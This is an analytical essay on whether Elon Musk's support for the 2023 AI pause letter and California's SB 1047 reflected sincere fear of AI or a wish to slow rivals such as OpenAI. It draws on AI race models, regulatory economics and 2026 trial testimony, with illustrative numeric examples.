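In the race models, a trailing developer therefore has a good reason to break a voluntary pause but a much weaker one to oppose an enforceable rule. The objection to a freeze depends on one developer gaining on another over time, which the models of Armstrong and Roussel leave out.

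### A freeze and a cap compared

Suppose a leader has a capability of 100, a follower has 70, and each gains 10 points a month. These numbers are invented, and real capability does not grow so smoothly. The table shows where each developer stands after six months, both in this case and if the follower gains 15 points a month instead.

| Rule | Leader | Follower gaining 10 a month | Gap | Follower gaining 15 a month | Gap |
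|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 160 | 130 | 30 | 160 | 0 |
| Freeze | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If both developers improve at the same speed, the follower is 30 points behind with or without a freeze. The freeze locks in a disadvantage only if the follower was catching up. A follower improving by 15 points a month would have drawn level by the end of the six months without the freeze. One improving by only 5 points a month would have been 60 points behind, so the freeze would help it. xAI may well have been catching up, since it went from incorporation to releasing Grok-3 in less than two years.

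The cap helps the follower at any of these speeds. At 10 points a month, the follower reaches 100 after three months, and then both developers wait. If they resume at equal speeds when the cap ends, they stay level.

However, the leader might still make progress during those six months, because the pause letter would have stopped the training of more powerful systems but not other research. If the leader could save half of its usual progress as unused research and apply it all when the cap ended, it would jump from 100 to 130 and recover its whole lead. This is an extreme case, because putting research into practice takes time and the follower could save up research too. Still, a cap on training helps a follower less than the table suggests.

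Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that something like a cap can arise without a regulator. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. In what they call the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then stops or slows down to let its rival or safety research catch up. Once both firms are level with safety research, they advance at its speed.

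The leader will slow down to let the follower catch up only under certain conditions. If the risk of disaster is too low, permanent pacing fails because either firm does better by racing. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races forever. The leader also has to believe that the follower will slow down after catching up. In one numerical example, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down races because it gets slightly more from racing (0.3448) than from slowing down until the rival draws level (0.3396). Hidden progress also makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

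For a trailing developer, praising a slowdown while building as fast as possible is consistent with this equilibrium, so it is not evidence of cheating, at least until the developer has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh mention Musk among the executives who supported pacing in September 2026 and note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

### Rules that cost rivals more

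A developer may also support a rule because it would raise other companies' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that this can be a better strategy than cutting prices to drive competitors out. A firm that cuts its prices loses money at once and may never recover it. If its rivals' costs rise instead, they produce less, and the firm can immediately raise its price or market share, even if the rivals stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing its backer virtually nothing.

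A firm can profit from this strategy even if the rule burdens it too. In Salop and Scheffman's basic model, higher costs for rivals allow the firm to charge more for the same output, and it gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. They cite earlier research on firms that seek costly regulation of their rivals and possibly of themselves. The fact that a rule would have applied to xAI does not by itself exclude a competitive motive.

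The model fits a trailing developer poorly in one respect, because the firm that raises costs in it is a dominant, low-cost firm with many small competitors. Salop and Scheffman's later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), showed that such strategies do not necessarily need market power in the classical sense. A smaller firm might therefore use them too, but it would need a rule that burdens larger rivals more than itself.

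Fixed compliance costs, by contrast, usually widen the gap. Suppose the leader in the example has an annual budget of $5 billion, the follower has $1 billion, and compliance costs each of them $20 million a year, which is 0.4% of the leader's budget and 2% of the follower's. If each developer's progress slows in proportion to the budget it loses, the gap after six months is about 31 points instead of 30. If compliance costs $200 million, or 4% of the leader's budget and 20% of the follower's, the gap grows to almost 40. These costs give a trailing developer good reason to fight an expensive rule, but a cheap one would barely affect it.

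A threshold can shift the burden back towards the leader. If only developers above 100 had to pay the $20 million, the follower would be exempt for about three months while it climbed from 70 to 100. The exemption would gain it a little over half a point of capability. It is valuable only if compliance is expensive or the follower is far below the threshold.

Competitive motives of this kind are hard to detect, because a public-spirited supporter of the same rule may say the same things. The title of Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors. Yandle came to the idea after reviewing proposed federal regulations as a government economist. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but some company representatives were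 afraid he would get rid of them.

Yandle's theory explains how a law can attract both kinds of supporter, but it does not identify which kind a particular person is, and someone could easily be both. One test is whether the person would still support the law if it closed his own business. If a Baptist owned a bar and still wanted it shut on Sundays, his moral motive would be fairly convincing.

### Which prediction fits the letter, and which fits SB 1047

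The pause letter fits the prediction that a trailing developer welcomes restraint. It called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which made it a cap, and xAI was about as far below the cap as a developer can be. On the scale of the example, suppose xAI started at 0 and gained 10 points a month, while the leader started at 100. After a six-month pause, xAI would have reached 60 without ever having to stop, and the leader would have stayed at 100 instead of advancing to 160. The gap would have shrunk from 100 points to 40.

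Musk would have had reason to sign the letter out of either commercial self-interest or sincere fear of AI, so his signature is little evidence of which motivated him. The commercial motive was probably weak, however, because the letter had no legal force and a six-month delay to GPT-4's successors would still have left xAI far behind.

SB 1047 would have let developers train models of any size if they met its conditions, so it would not have held the leaders in place while xAI caught up. Its duties might not have slowed them much either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs that must all devote a fixed share of their resources to safety. When that share is 25%, the labs put all of the remaining 75% into research, compared with 50% at the paper's baseline, and this faster racing offsets part of the extra safety.

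The bill's compute threshold would not have helped xAI much either. Such a threshold protects developers that use little computing power, and xAI, though behind its rivals in capability, was preparing to train with an enormous amount. Grok-3 would probably have been the first covered model, so the bill would not have burdened xAI's rivals before it burdened xAI.

On commercial grounds alone, we would expect xAI to have opposed SB 1047, or at least stayed quiet. But I don't put much weight on this prediction, because the likely costs were modest.

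A compliance programme costing $10 million a year, for example, would have been about 4% of the minimum cost of training Grok-3. The bill would also have applied to every large developer, and in the race models a trailing developer has some reason to accept safety duties that also bind its rivals. Musk's endorsement went against xAI's narrow commercial interest, but probably not by much.

### What the models leave out

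The models treat the danger of AI as known, but developers disagree about it enormously. Roussel and colleagues assume catastrophe would be equally bad for both states in their model, and suggest differing beliefs as a subject for future work. Beliefs could easily matter more than position in the race. In the example above, a laggard would pause voluntarily if the frontrunner did, provided it thought catastrophe was three times as bad as a safe win is good. An owner with that view might accept even a freeze that left his company behind, and would hardly need a competitive reason to support SB 1047.

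A company that is behind but expects to lead within a year may judge a rule by how it treats leaders. In August 2024, xAI's Memphis cluster had just opened, so Musk may not have expected the company to stay behind for much longer.

The models also assume that each developer has a single, consistent interest. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state's decisions come from many people with their own aims. xAI presents almost the opposite problem, because Musk alone controlled the company and could use it for purposes that had little to do with its profits. He also owned or ran other businesses and was publicly known for having warned about AI for a decade.

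The race models represent personal hostility only as enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues assume is equal between all teams. Musk's quarrel was with OpenAI in particular. Someone who mainly wanted to stop one rival would gain little from a safety standard that left that rival ahead, and much more from a cap set at the level of the rival's newest AI model.

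## The case that he meant it

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might accept a rule that costs his company money, or even puts it behind its rivals. If Musk believed the warnings he had been giving since 2014, he had reason enough to sign the pause letter and endorse SB 1047, even if he had no plan to gain on competitors. He gave many of those warnings, and donated some money to AI safety research, years before he founded xAI. It is harder to explain why a man with these fears would start an AI company.

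### Warnings and money before xAI

In October 2014, when he had no AI laboratory, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Pastis recounts that he compared AI developers to the man in a story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water, and added that it never works out. In the same talk, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI.

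In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which would publish the pause letter eight years later, for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The institute granted the money to outside researchers, starting with 37 projects that summer. The gift was roughly a thousandth of his fortune, so he is unlikely to have felt the loss. But the subject was obscure, and the grants gave him no product or stake in one. If he had only wanted to look good, he could have picked a more popular cause, so the gift is stronger evidence of sincerity than its size suggests.

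He put more money into OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 because, according to TIME (2026), he was worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. He had spoken of contributing up to $1 billion, but when his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, he put the actual figure at $38 million, according to Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) live blog for The Verge. He made his last quarterly donation in May 2017 and testified that he had lost faith in OpenAI's direction.

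Musk's $38 million in donations to OpenAI suggest that his concern about AI was sincere, because the sum was large and a nonprofit offers its donors no financial return. The donations are weaker evidence that he wanted AI to slow down, because OpenAI was using the money to compete with Google. In 2016 Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that Google's DeepMind was moving very fast. He worried that making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake and had left it with too little urgency.

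Musk has feared both that nobody will be able to control AI and that the wrong people will. The first fear is a reason for everyone to slow down, but the second can be a reason to speed up. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, argued during the trial that his AI ambitions were about control and never about safety. That reading fits the founding of OpenAI fairly well, but it doesn't fit his speech at MIT, because an AI that nobody can control, like the demon he described there, would be no use to anyone who wants power.

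In July 2017 Musk asked a meeting of US governors to regulate AI, which he called "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He told them that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harm some people but not society as a whole. A month later he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". He had a little to lose by then, since Tesla was selling cars with driver-assistance software, which a broad AI law might have covered. But few legislators would have responded to a warning about civilisation by regulating such software.

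He also had some sympathy with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. VentureBeat noted that Musk had called the writings of William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the movement, "a close match for my philosophy".

Musk sacrificed little by warning about AI in speeches and posts. The warnings brought him attention and a reputation for foresight, and they probably helped OpenAI recruit researchers who shared his worries. Their timing is better evidence that he meant them, because a wish to protect xAI cannot explain a speech he gave nine years before xAI existed. His interests changed several times over that decade, as he helped to found OpenAI, left it and later started a competitor, yet he kept giving much the same warning. He very likely believed it, but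 it is still unclear how much that belief influenced him in 2023 and 2024, when he had other reasons to act.

### "Over 20 years" of advocacy

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited technology executives to a closed forum on AI. Musk told reporters afterwards that the industry needed a "referee". Schumer said that when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised a hand, including the heads of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Musk's appearance at the forum is therefore almost no evidence that he sincerely supported regulation. His endorsement of SB 1047 the following year is stronger evidence, because all three of those companies resisted the bill despite their leaders' support for regulation in general.

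Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quoted the endorsement, in which Musk claimed to have advocated AI regulation "for over 20 years", or since before August 2004. The known public record of his advocacy starts about ten years before the endorsement, with the MIT talk in 2014. He may have argued for regulation in private before that, but he has overstated his record elsewhere. In 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, more than two and a half times the figure he later gave in court.

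The exaggeration does not mean Musk's belief was insincere. The post compared AI with other regulated technologies, and he had made the same comparison to the governors seven years earlier, citing cars, planes, drugs and food.

At the trial William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk whether he had ever posted about AI regulation on Twitter or X. Musk did not know off the top of his head, according to Lopatto and Robertson. He had endorsed SB 1047 there twenty months before, so he failed to mention some of the best evidence for his own sincerity. He would presumably have had the endorsement ready if he had backed the bill for show, but also if the bill had mattered a great deal to him. Savitt also seemed to doubt that Musk had ever discussed AI safety with President Obama, and asked whether any press report or White House statement mentioned it.

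Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 came closer to acting against his own interests than anything else he said or signed about AI, because the bill would have bound xAI. But the burden on xAI would probably have been modest, and Musk contributed nothing to the campaign beyond a post.

The Washington Times (2024) reported the endorsement alongside Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity. If he meant that number, restraint could have been worthwhile even for a developer that was behind. In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, when the chance of catastrophe is 15%, the laggard joins a voluntary pause if it considers catastrophe at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. At 20%, that threshold falls to about 1.8 times. Most people would surely rate human extinction as worse than that. Musk's 20% was a loose guess about AI in general and doesn't fit the model exactly,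 but the comparison shows how quickly a high estimate of the danger can outweigh a company's place in the race.

Yet Musk also thought that people should develop AI anyway, and he was developing it himself.

### Why he built what he feared

On 12 July 2023, the day he announced xAI, Musk joined Congressmen Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher for an online conversation about AI. He told them that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, NBC San Diego reported. He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Two days later, in a talk on Twitter, he said he wanted to influence the future and did not want to be sidelined, according to Fortune (2023). *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) notes that he also called xAI a "third option".

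He argued that if somebody was going to build superhuman AI whatever he did, it was better for him to be among the builders. He had some reason to distrust the others. In a television interview that May, he had described Google's co-founder Larry Page as "cavalier" about the technology.

This is consistent with asking everyone to stop. Musk's remarks imply that he would most like a general pause, would next prefer a race that included xAI, and would least like a race without it. Call the values of these outcomes P, R₁ and R₀. Let p be the chance of a pause if he stays out of the race, and let d be the amount by which his entry reduces that chance. Entering the race is then the better choice if

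(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) > d(P − R₁).

Suppose the chance of a pause is 5%, and Musk's entry into the AI race would lower it to 4%. He should enter if the improvement xAI would make to the race is worth just over 1% of the further improvement a pause would bring. Someone who thinks a pause is very unlikely can therefore justify starting a company by believing it would make the race slightly better. He can still sincerely call for a pause, because he wants that outcome most.

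But if xAI would not make the race any better, R₁ is no greater than R₀ and the argument fails however unlikely a pause is. Musk thought xAI would help because he believed the safest AI is one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He expected an AI with the goal of understanding the universe to be "pro-humanity" because it would find people interesting. This is a weak reason to expect safety, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them, and a curious AI might need only a few people to study. Musk's reasoning also assumes that a developer can reliably make an AI curious, but giving an AI any intended goal is a large part of the safety problem.

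Adding a competitor may also make everyone less careful. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where each team knows only its own capability, a fully hostile team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 when it has one rival and 0.5 when it has two. A third option has to be much safer than the other two to make up for that.

Musk's own testimony weakened the case for xAI further. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Lopatto and Robertson reported that when Savitt asked whether this concern applied to xAI, which also seeks profit, Musk agreed that it was an issue across the board. He also thought xAI would probably not be the first to build AI as capable as a human. An AI company that is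 neither safer than its rivals nor likely to get there first can do little to improve the outcome. But Musk testified three years after founding xAI, and may have been more hopeful in 2023.

We also can't infer much about his sincerity from his decision to found xAI, because an ambitious man with no fear of AI would have done the same. Musk had plainly hated missing out. Pastis reported that in the May interview he called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can also argue that it is better to build AI oneself. Musk and his co-founders acted on that argument in 2015 by starting OpenAI to compete with Google, and he acted on it again eight years later by starting xAI to compete with OpenAI.

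Musk could have made his support for the pause much more convincing by announcing his company when he signed the letter and promising to hold it back if the others stopped. No such promise is known, and he was buying AI processors that spring. By July, before the six months he had asked for were over, he was calling a pause unrealistic. He had incorporated xAI two weeks before the letter came out, so he had probably expected it to fail, although he may instead have lost hope when the laboratories ignored it.

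### His testimony about the letter

On 30 April 2026, Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed too. Lopatto and Robertson write that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing shows that the company already existed.

His answer explains why he kept quiet about xAI, but not why he signed. It also supports the view that he gave up almost nothing by signing, since he himself was playing down the letter's importance. A person can sincerely sign a letter that he expects to achieve little, as people often do with petitions. But someone who thought the letter might stop the most dangerous technology in the world would have had good reason to disclose an interest that could discredit it.

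The jury heard little else about his fears. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers excluded testimony on extinction, over the protests of Musk's lawyers, because the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity. She had already objected that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the dangers his lawyers described, Newsday reported. Fortune (2026) quoted her as adding that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

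Testimony is normally better evidence than a post, because lying under oath is a crime. But Musk had an unusually strong reason to present himself as a defender of AI safety in this case, since he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning a mission to benefit humanity. His testimony did not always fit that image. According to Axios, when a lawyer asked him about OpenAI's "safety card", he smiled and asked why it would be a card. The term is an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's risks and test results, and xAI publishes similar documents that it calls "model cards". He may have been mocking the lawyer's wording, but the reply did not suggest much interest in how companies test their models.

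### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Musk's choice of safety adviser is stronger evidence than anything he said at the trial. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks predicted that Musk would return to "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. But when reports of a new Musk company appeared, the Center for AI Safety newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, warned that the company would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and xAI eventually recruited Hendrycks as a safety adviser.

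According to TIME's profile of Hendrycks, he met Musk late in the process and raised the danger of competitive pressure, and Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks stood by the newsletter's warning after he joined xAI. He expected the company to become a leading developer with or without him and preferred to be there advising it. Musk makes a similar argument, on a larger scale, for building AI.

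Hendrycks took $1 a year and no equity from xAI, so he had no financial stake in the company's success. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, for $12 a year.

*Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Hendrycks had by then also played a big part in drafting SB 1047. The advocacy arm of his centre co-sponsored the bill. Critics accused him of a conflict of interest because he had invested in Gray Swan AI, which was developing tools to audit AI models, and they argued that the bill would create customers for it. He replied that he would give up the investment and keep advising Gray Swan unpaid.

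SB 1047 would have covered xAI's own next model, so Musk's adviser, Hendrycks, probably didn't write it to hurt Musk's competitors. His advisory role more plausibly helps to explain the endorsement. Musk could talk directly to one of the people who knew the bill best, and he already trusted Hendrycks's judgment on AI risk. He could have backed the bill on Hendrycks's advice without studying the details, which would fit a post that mentioned none of them.

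Hendrycks's appointment was a weak signal that Musk meant it. Musk paid him a dollar a year and risked some embarrassment, while xAI gained credibility from having a well-known critic of the AI race on its website. An outside adviser also has no power to stop a release. Musk sent a slightly stronger signal by keeping Hendrycks on after Hendrycks began working on a law that would bind xAI. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore conference on AI, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) did the same in February 2026, after Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led the company's safety work, had left.

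Hendrycks's role had probably ended by 18 November 2026, when he spoke at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. The moderator introduced him as someone who had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, developers could still sell access to their existing models and make them more secure, and narrow systems such as DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold would be exempt. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink with Musk, objected on the same panel that enforcing such a pause would require a surveillance state.

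Hendrycks was asking for more than the 2023 letter had, since he did not set a six-month term. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. SB 1047 was the kind of rule he had once preferred, and Musk was one of the few owners of a large AI company to support it.

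## The case that he wanted to slow his rivals

When Musk signed the pause letter, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, while he had a new company, a few researchers and no model. A rule that stopped OpenAI where it was and let less advanced developers continue would have suited a rich new entrant very well. Musk called for that rule without telling the public that he had started a competing company.

OpenAI made the fullest version of this accusation in counterclaims filed against Musk on 9 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) alleged that he incorporated xAI quietly and then backed a moratorium whose effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". It also alleged that he spent the months before announcing xAI recruiting researchers by promising them a rival to OpenAI. These are a competitor's allegations, not court findings, but public records and press reports from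 spring 2023 support parts of them.

### March and April 2023

| Date in 2023 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By early March | Twitter hires two DeepMind researchers | Press reports |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada | State business register |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Public announcement |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | Date on the letter |
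| 29 March | The press reports Musk's signature | List of signatories |
| 11 April | Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 processors | Unnamed sources |
| 14 April | News outlets report the incorporation | State business register |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI | Public announcement |

The incorporation is the best-documented fact in the case against Musk, because state records show the date and his role as sole director. Fox Business also found in the filing that the company had authorised 100 million shares, which would allow for outside investors but does not show that he had any. Musk formed the company five days before GPT-4 came out, so that model's public success cannot have prompted him, although ChatGPT's success over the winter may have.

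The exact date he signed the letter is less clear. Verdict gave 22 March, which is the date of the letter itself. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported on 29 March that he had signed. Musk therefore probably signed between 13 and 20 days after he incorporated xAI.

The coverage of the processors comes from a single Business Insider report, which Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) repeated on 12 April. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk setting up generative-AI project at Twitter, report claims* attributed the story to two people familiar with the matter. They told Insider that Musk had bought around 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI models, for tens of millions of dollars. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*,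 Insider's sources described a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The outlets that repeated the story did not independently confirm it. They described the purchase only as recent, so Musk may have bought the chips before or after he signed the letter.

The chips were apparently for Twitter. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* placed them in one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. When the Nevada filing surfaced on 14 April, Agence France-Presse's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported the new company and the Twitter project separately. There is no good evidence that xAI itself bought 10,000 processors that spring, though this matters little for Musk's motive, since he controlled both companies.

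Engadget reported that Musk hired the two researchers more than a month before the processor report, so in early March at the latest. Digital Trends named them as Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss. Babuschkin was the senior xAI employee whom Hendrycks later emailed about safety. So Musk was already assembling a team when he signed the letter, whenever he bought the chips.

By a rough calculation, a six-month pause might not have given Musk's researchers enough time to train one model of GPT-4's size. The reports did not identify his 10,000 chips, but suppose they were A100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used before the H100. Together they could perform about 3.1 × 10^18 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, reaching Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute would take 78 days, or about 195 days at a more realistic 40% efficiency. Installing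 the chips and preparing the data would have taken more time.

### Who accused him, and what he replied

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was among the first to question the motives behind the letter. TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI* places his CNBC interview in the week after news of the letter broke, before the reports about the processors and the Nevada filing. Jackson, in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman takes another dig at Elon Musk*, quoted him as saying that some of the effort was less well-intentioned, "like 'Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up'". In May, Hoffman said at the Milken Institute that Musk had been trying to hire a team and start an AI project while signing the letter. The dates of the two DeepMind hires support this claim.

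Hoffman had commercial interests of his own. Fortune (2023) identified him as a co-founder of Inflection AI, which was also developing AI models, and he sat on the board of Microsoft, which was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. He also disagreed with the letter on safety grounds, because he thought larger models were easier to align with human interests. He was still critical of Musk's AI business in 2026, when he called xAI "a complete train wreck", according to Fortune (2026).

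Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI, made the accusation in May 2023, after the filing had surfaced. He told Bloomberg News there was an 80% chance that Musk had called for a slowdown "so he could catch up" (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Khosla stood to lose money if OpenAI had to stop. He also believed that the United States was in a race with China that it must not lose, so he would probably have opposed the letter regardless of who signed it.

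Khosla thought Musk needed AI for Tesla's cars and for robots as well as for a chatbot. This gives Musk a motive apart from xAI, but the letter would have done little to serve it. Tesla's competitors in self-driving cars did not depend on models more powerful than GPT-4, so a halt to such models would not have slowed them much.

Mike Rhodes, who heads a British marketing agency and had no obvious stake in the dispute, told Verdict that "a cynic might say" Musk wanted progress halted until his project at Twitter had caught up. But Rhodes, like Khosla and Hoffman, offered no inside knowledge. All three inferred a motive from Musk's position and the timing, as anyone could once the filing was public.

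Musk did not respond to requests for comment on Khosla's accusation, and did not immediately respond to Insider's request about Hoffman's. Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*, reported that Tesla did not immediately respond either. Musk came closest to an answer that year on 16 June, at the VivaTech conference in France. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to say for the record that there should be one. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk had acted to hobble OpenAI, especially after he founded xAI, according to Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*. Musk replied that the letter was open and non-binding, but did not address whether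 he had wanted time to catch up.

### What he could have gained from a pause he did not expect

If Musk was telling the truth at VivaTech, he did not sign expecting to gain six months on OpenAI. He may have been defending himself, since he said this only after people had accused him of trying to catch up. But Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported on 30 March that few in the industry expected a pause, whether voluntary or ordered by government. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI start-up Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable".

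The low odds of a pause do not rule out a competitive motive for signing. To use invented numbers, if a six-month halt would have been worth $1 billion to Musk's company, and his signature raised its chances by a tenth of a percentage point, signing would have had an expected value of $1 million. But that may have been a weak motive for Musk, who was one of the richest people in the world and was exposing himself to a charge of hypocrisy.

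If Musk was acting strategically, he might also have valued the publicity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the letter was probably meant as a "conversation starter". A public argument about whether GPT-4's successors were too dangerous to build was inconvenient for OpenAI while it was trying to sell GPT-4. Signing may also have made Musk's project more attractive to researchers who worried about safety, although some would have been put off by an employer who said one thing and did another. Publicity is a more plausible strategic motive than wanting time to catch up, because it does not depend on anyone pausing. It is also much harder to test, because a sincere signatory would have wanted the same public argument.

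Google, Cohere and Inflection should have wanted the pause too if it was a good opportunity for developers behind OpenAI. Google's Bard was behind ChatGPT, and the other two companies were much smaller than OpenAI. But Pichai would not commit Google to a pause, arguing that it would not be effective without government involvement. Cohere's Gomez dismissed the idea, and Inflection's Hoffman attacked it. This suggests that being behind was not enough to make a company want a pause, or at least that its leaders saw little chance of getting one.

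Musk risked less by calling for a halt than Google, Cohere or Inflection would have, which supports the strategic case. Their businesses could suffer if customers and investors became frightened of AI, while xAI had no product or customers. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board, which gave him a reason to protect OpenAI that outweighed anything Inflection might have gained from a halt.

A cap at GPT-4's level would also have given Google a better chance to catch up than it gave Musk. Google already had the researchers, chips and data to train a model of that size, and announced one in December. After six months, Musk could easily have faced two companies at GPT-4's level instead of one, and the second would have been Google, whose power over AI had worried him enough that he helped start OpenAI. A strategist in his position might still have accepted that, but it makes the pause a less attractive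 plan than OpenAI's lawyers implied.

### Whether the organisers knew about xAI

There is no known evidence that the Future of Life Institute or the other signatories knew about xAI when they published the letter. They could have found the company on Nevada's public register, but no news outlet is known to have reported it before 14 April. The institute had already released its answers to questions about the letter on 31 March, and it is not known to have replied to the charge that Musk wanted to catch up.

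Some people in the industry evidently knew or guessed that he was planning something. The DeepMind researchers knew who had hired them, and Hoffman had suggested by early April that some supporters of the pause hoped to speed up their own work. But people who knew that Musk had hired two researchers for Twitter did not necessarily know that he had formed a separate AI company.

Musk's motives do not explain why the letter exists. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed it, most of whom had nothing to gain from slowing OpenAI. Agence France-Presse called the institute "Musk-funded", and he had given it $10 million in 2015, but there is no evidence that he wrote the letter or chose GPT-4 as its limit. If he had, the limit's convenience for xAI would be strong evidence that he acted strategically. As far as the record shows, he was offered a text that happened to suit his company and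 signed it.

The secrecy is the most suspicious part, but it was not very thorough. Musk put his own name on a public filing, which reporters found sixteen days after they reported his signature. Someone planning to hide a competing interest for six months could have made a lawyer the director. Musk may not have expected anyone to look, or may not have thought it mattered.

### SB 1047 as a burden on rivals

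SB 1047 had a much better chance of becoming law than the pause did. Anyone using regulation to raise rivals' costs would look for duties that were harder for those rivals to meet than for their own company. Several of the bill's duties were harder for xAI's rivals, but mostly for Meta and Google, not OpenAI.

Meta had the most to lose because it let anyone download the weights of Llama, and the bill would have required it to take reasonable care over modified copies it could not recall. Its largest Llama model was at 38% of the compute threshold in 2024, so a successor could well have crossed it. xAI had released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, but kept its newer ones closed. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in 2026 whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, he answered "No, but it will", according to trial coverage that AIChief's *An “ongoing conversation” around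 open source* republished. A company that releases only its older models has much less to fear from such a rule than Meta did.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI complicates the strategic explanation. He sued in February 2024, partly to make the company open-source its latest technology, according to OpenAI's counterclaims. SB 1047 would have made it riskier for any developer to open-source a covered model, so the bill he endorsed would have discouraged the kind of release his lawsuit sought.

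SB 1047 would have required Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud provider, to identify their largest computing customers. xAI would not have had to do this as long as it kept its cluster for itself. The extra work would not have been expensive, because few customers can spend $100 million on a training run, and a cloud provider would normally already know who they were.

OpenAI had a particular reason to worry about the bill's protections for employees. In 2024, former staff complained publicly about exit agreements that discouraged them from criticising the company. SB 1047 would have barred OpenAI from using such agreements to stop employees from reporting concerns about catastrophic risk to the authorities. xAI was younger and had fewer former employees, so it probably faced fewer such complaints in 2024. But the bill would have protected its staff equally, and this would have done little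 harm to a company that obeyed the law.

Liability is harder to compare, since it would have affected the companies in at least three ways:

- **Use.** A widely used model gives people more opportunities to misuse it. OpenAI wrote in its counterclaims that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of ChatGPT every week, which was far more than used Grok.
- **Wealth.** A company cannot pay more than it has. If a court awarded $50 billion in damages, Google could pay it, but a company worth $20 billion would lose only $20 billion before going bankrupt. A smaller company therefore has less to fear from the very largest awards.
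- **Training costs.** The bill's maximum fines rose with these costs. Grok-3 used about three times as much compute as the estimate for Claude Opus 4, so at equal prices xAI's maximum fine would have been three times as large as Anthropic's.

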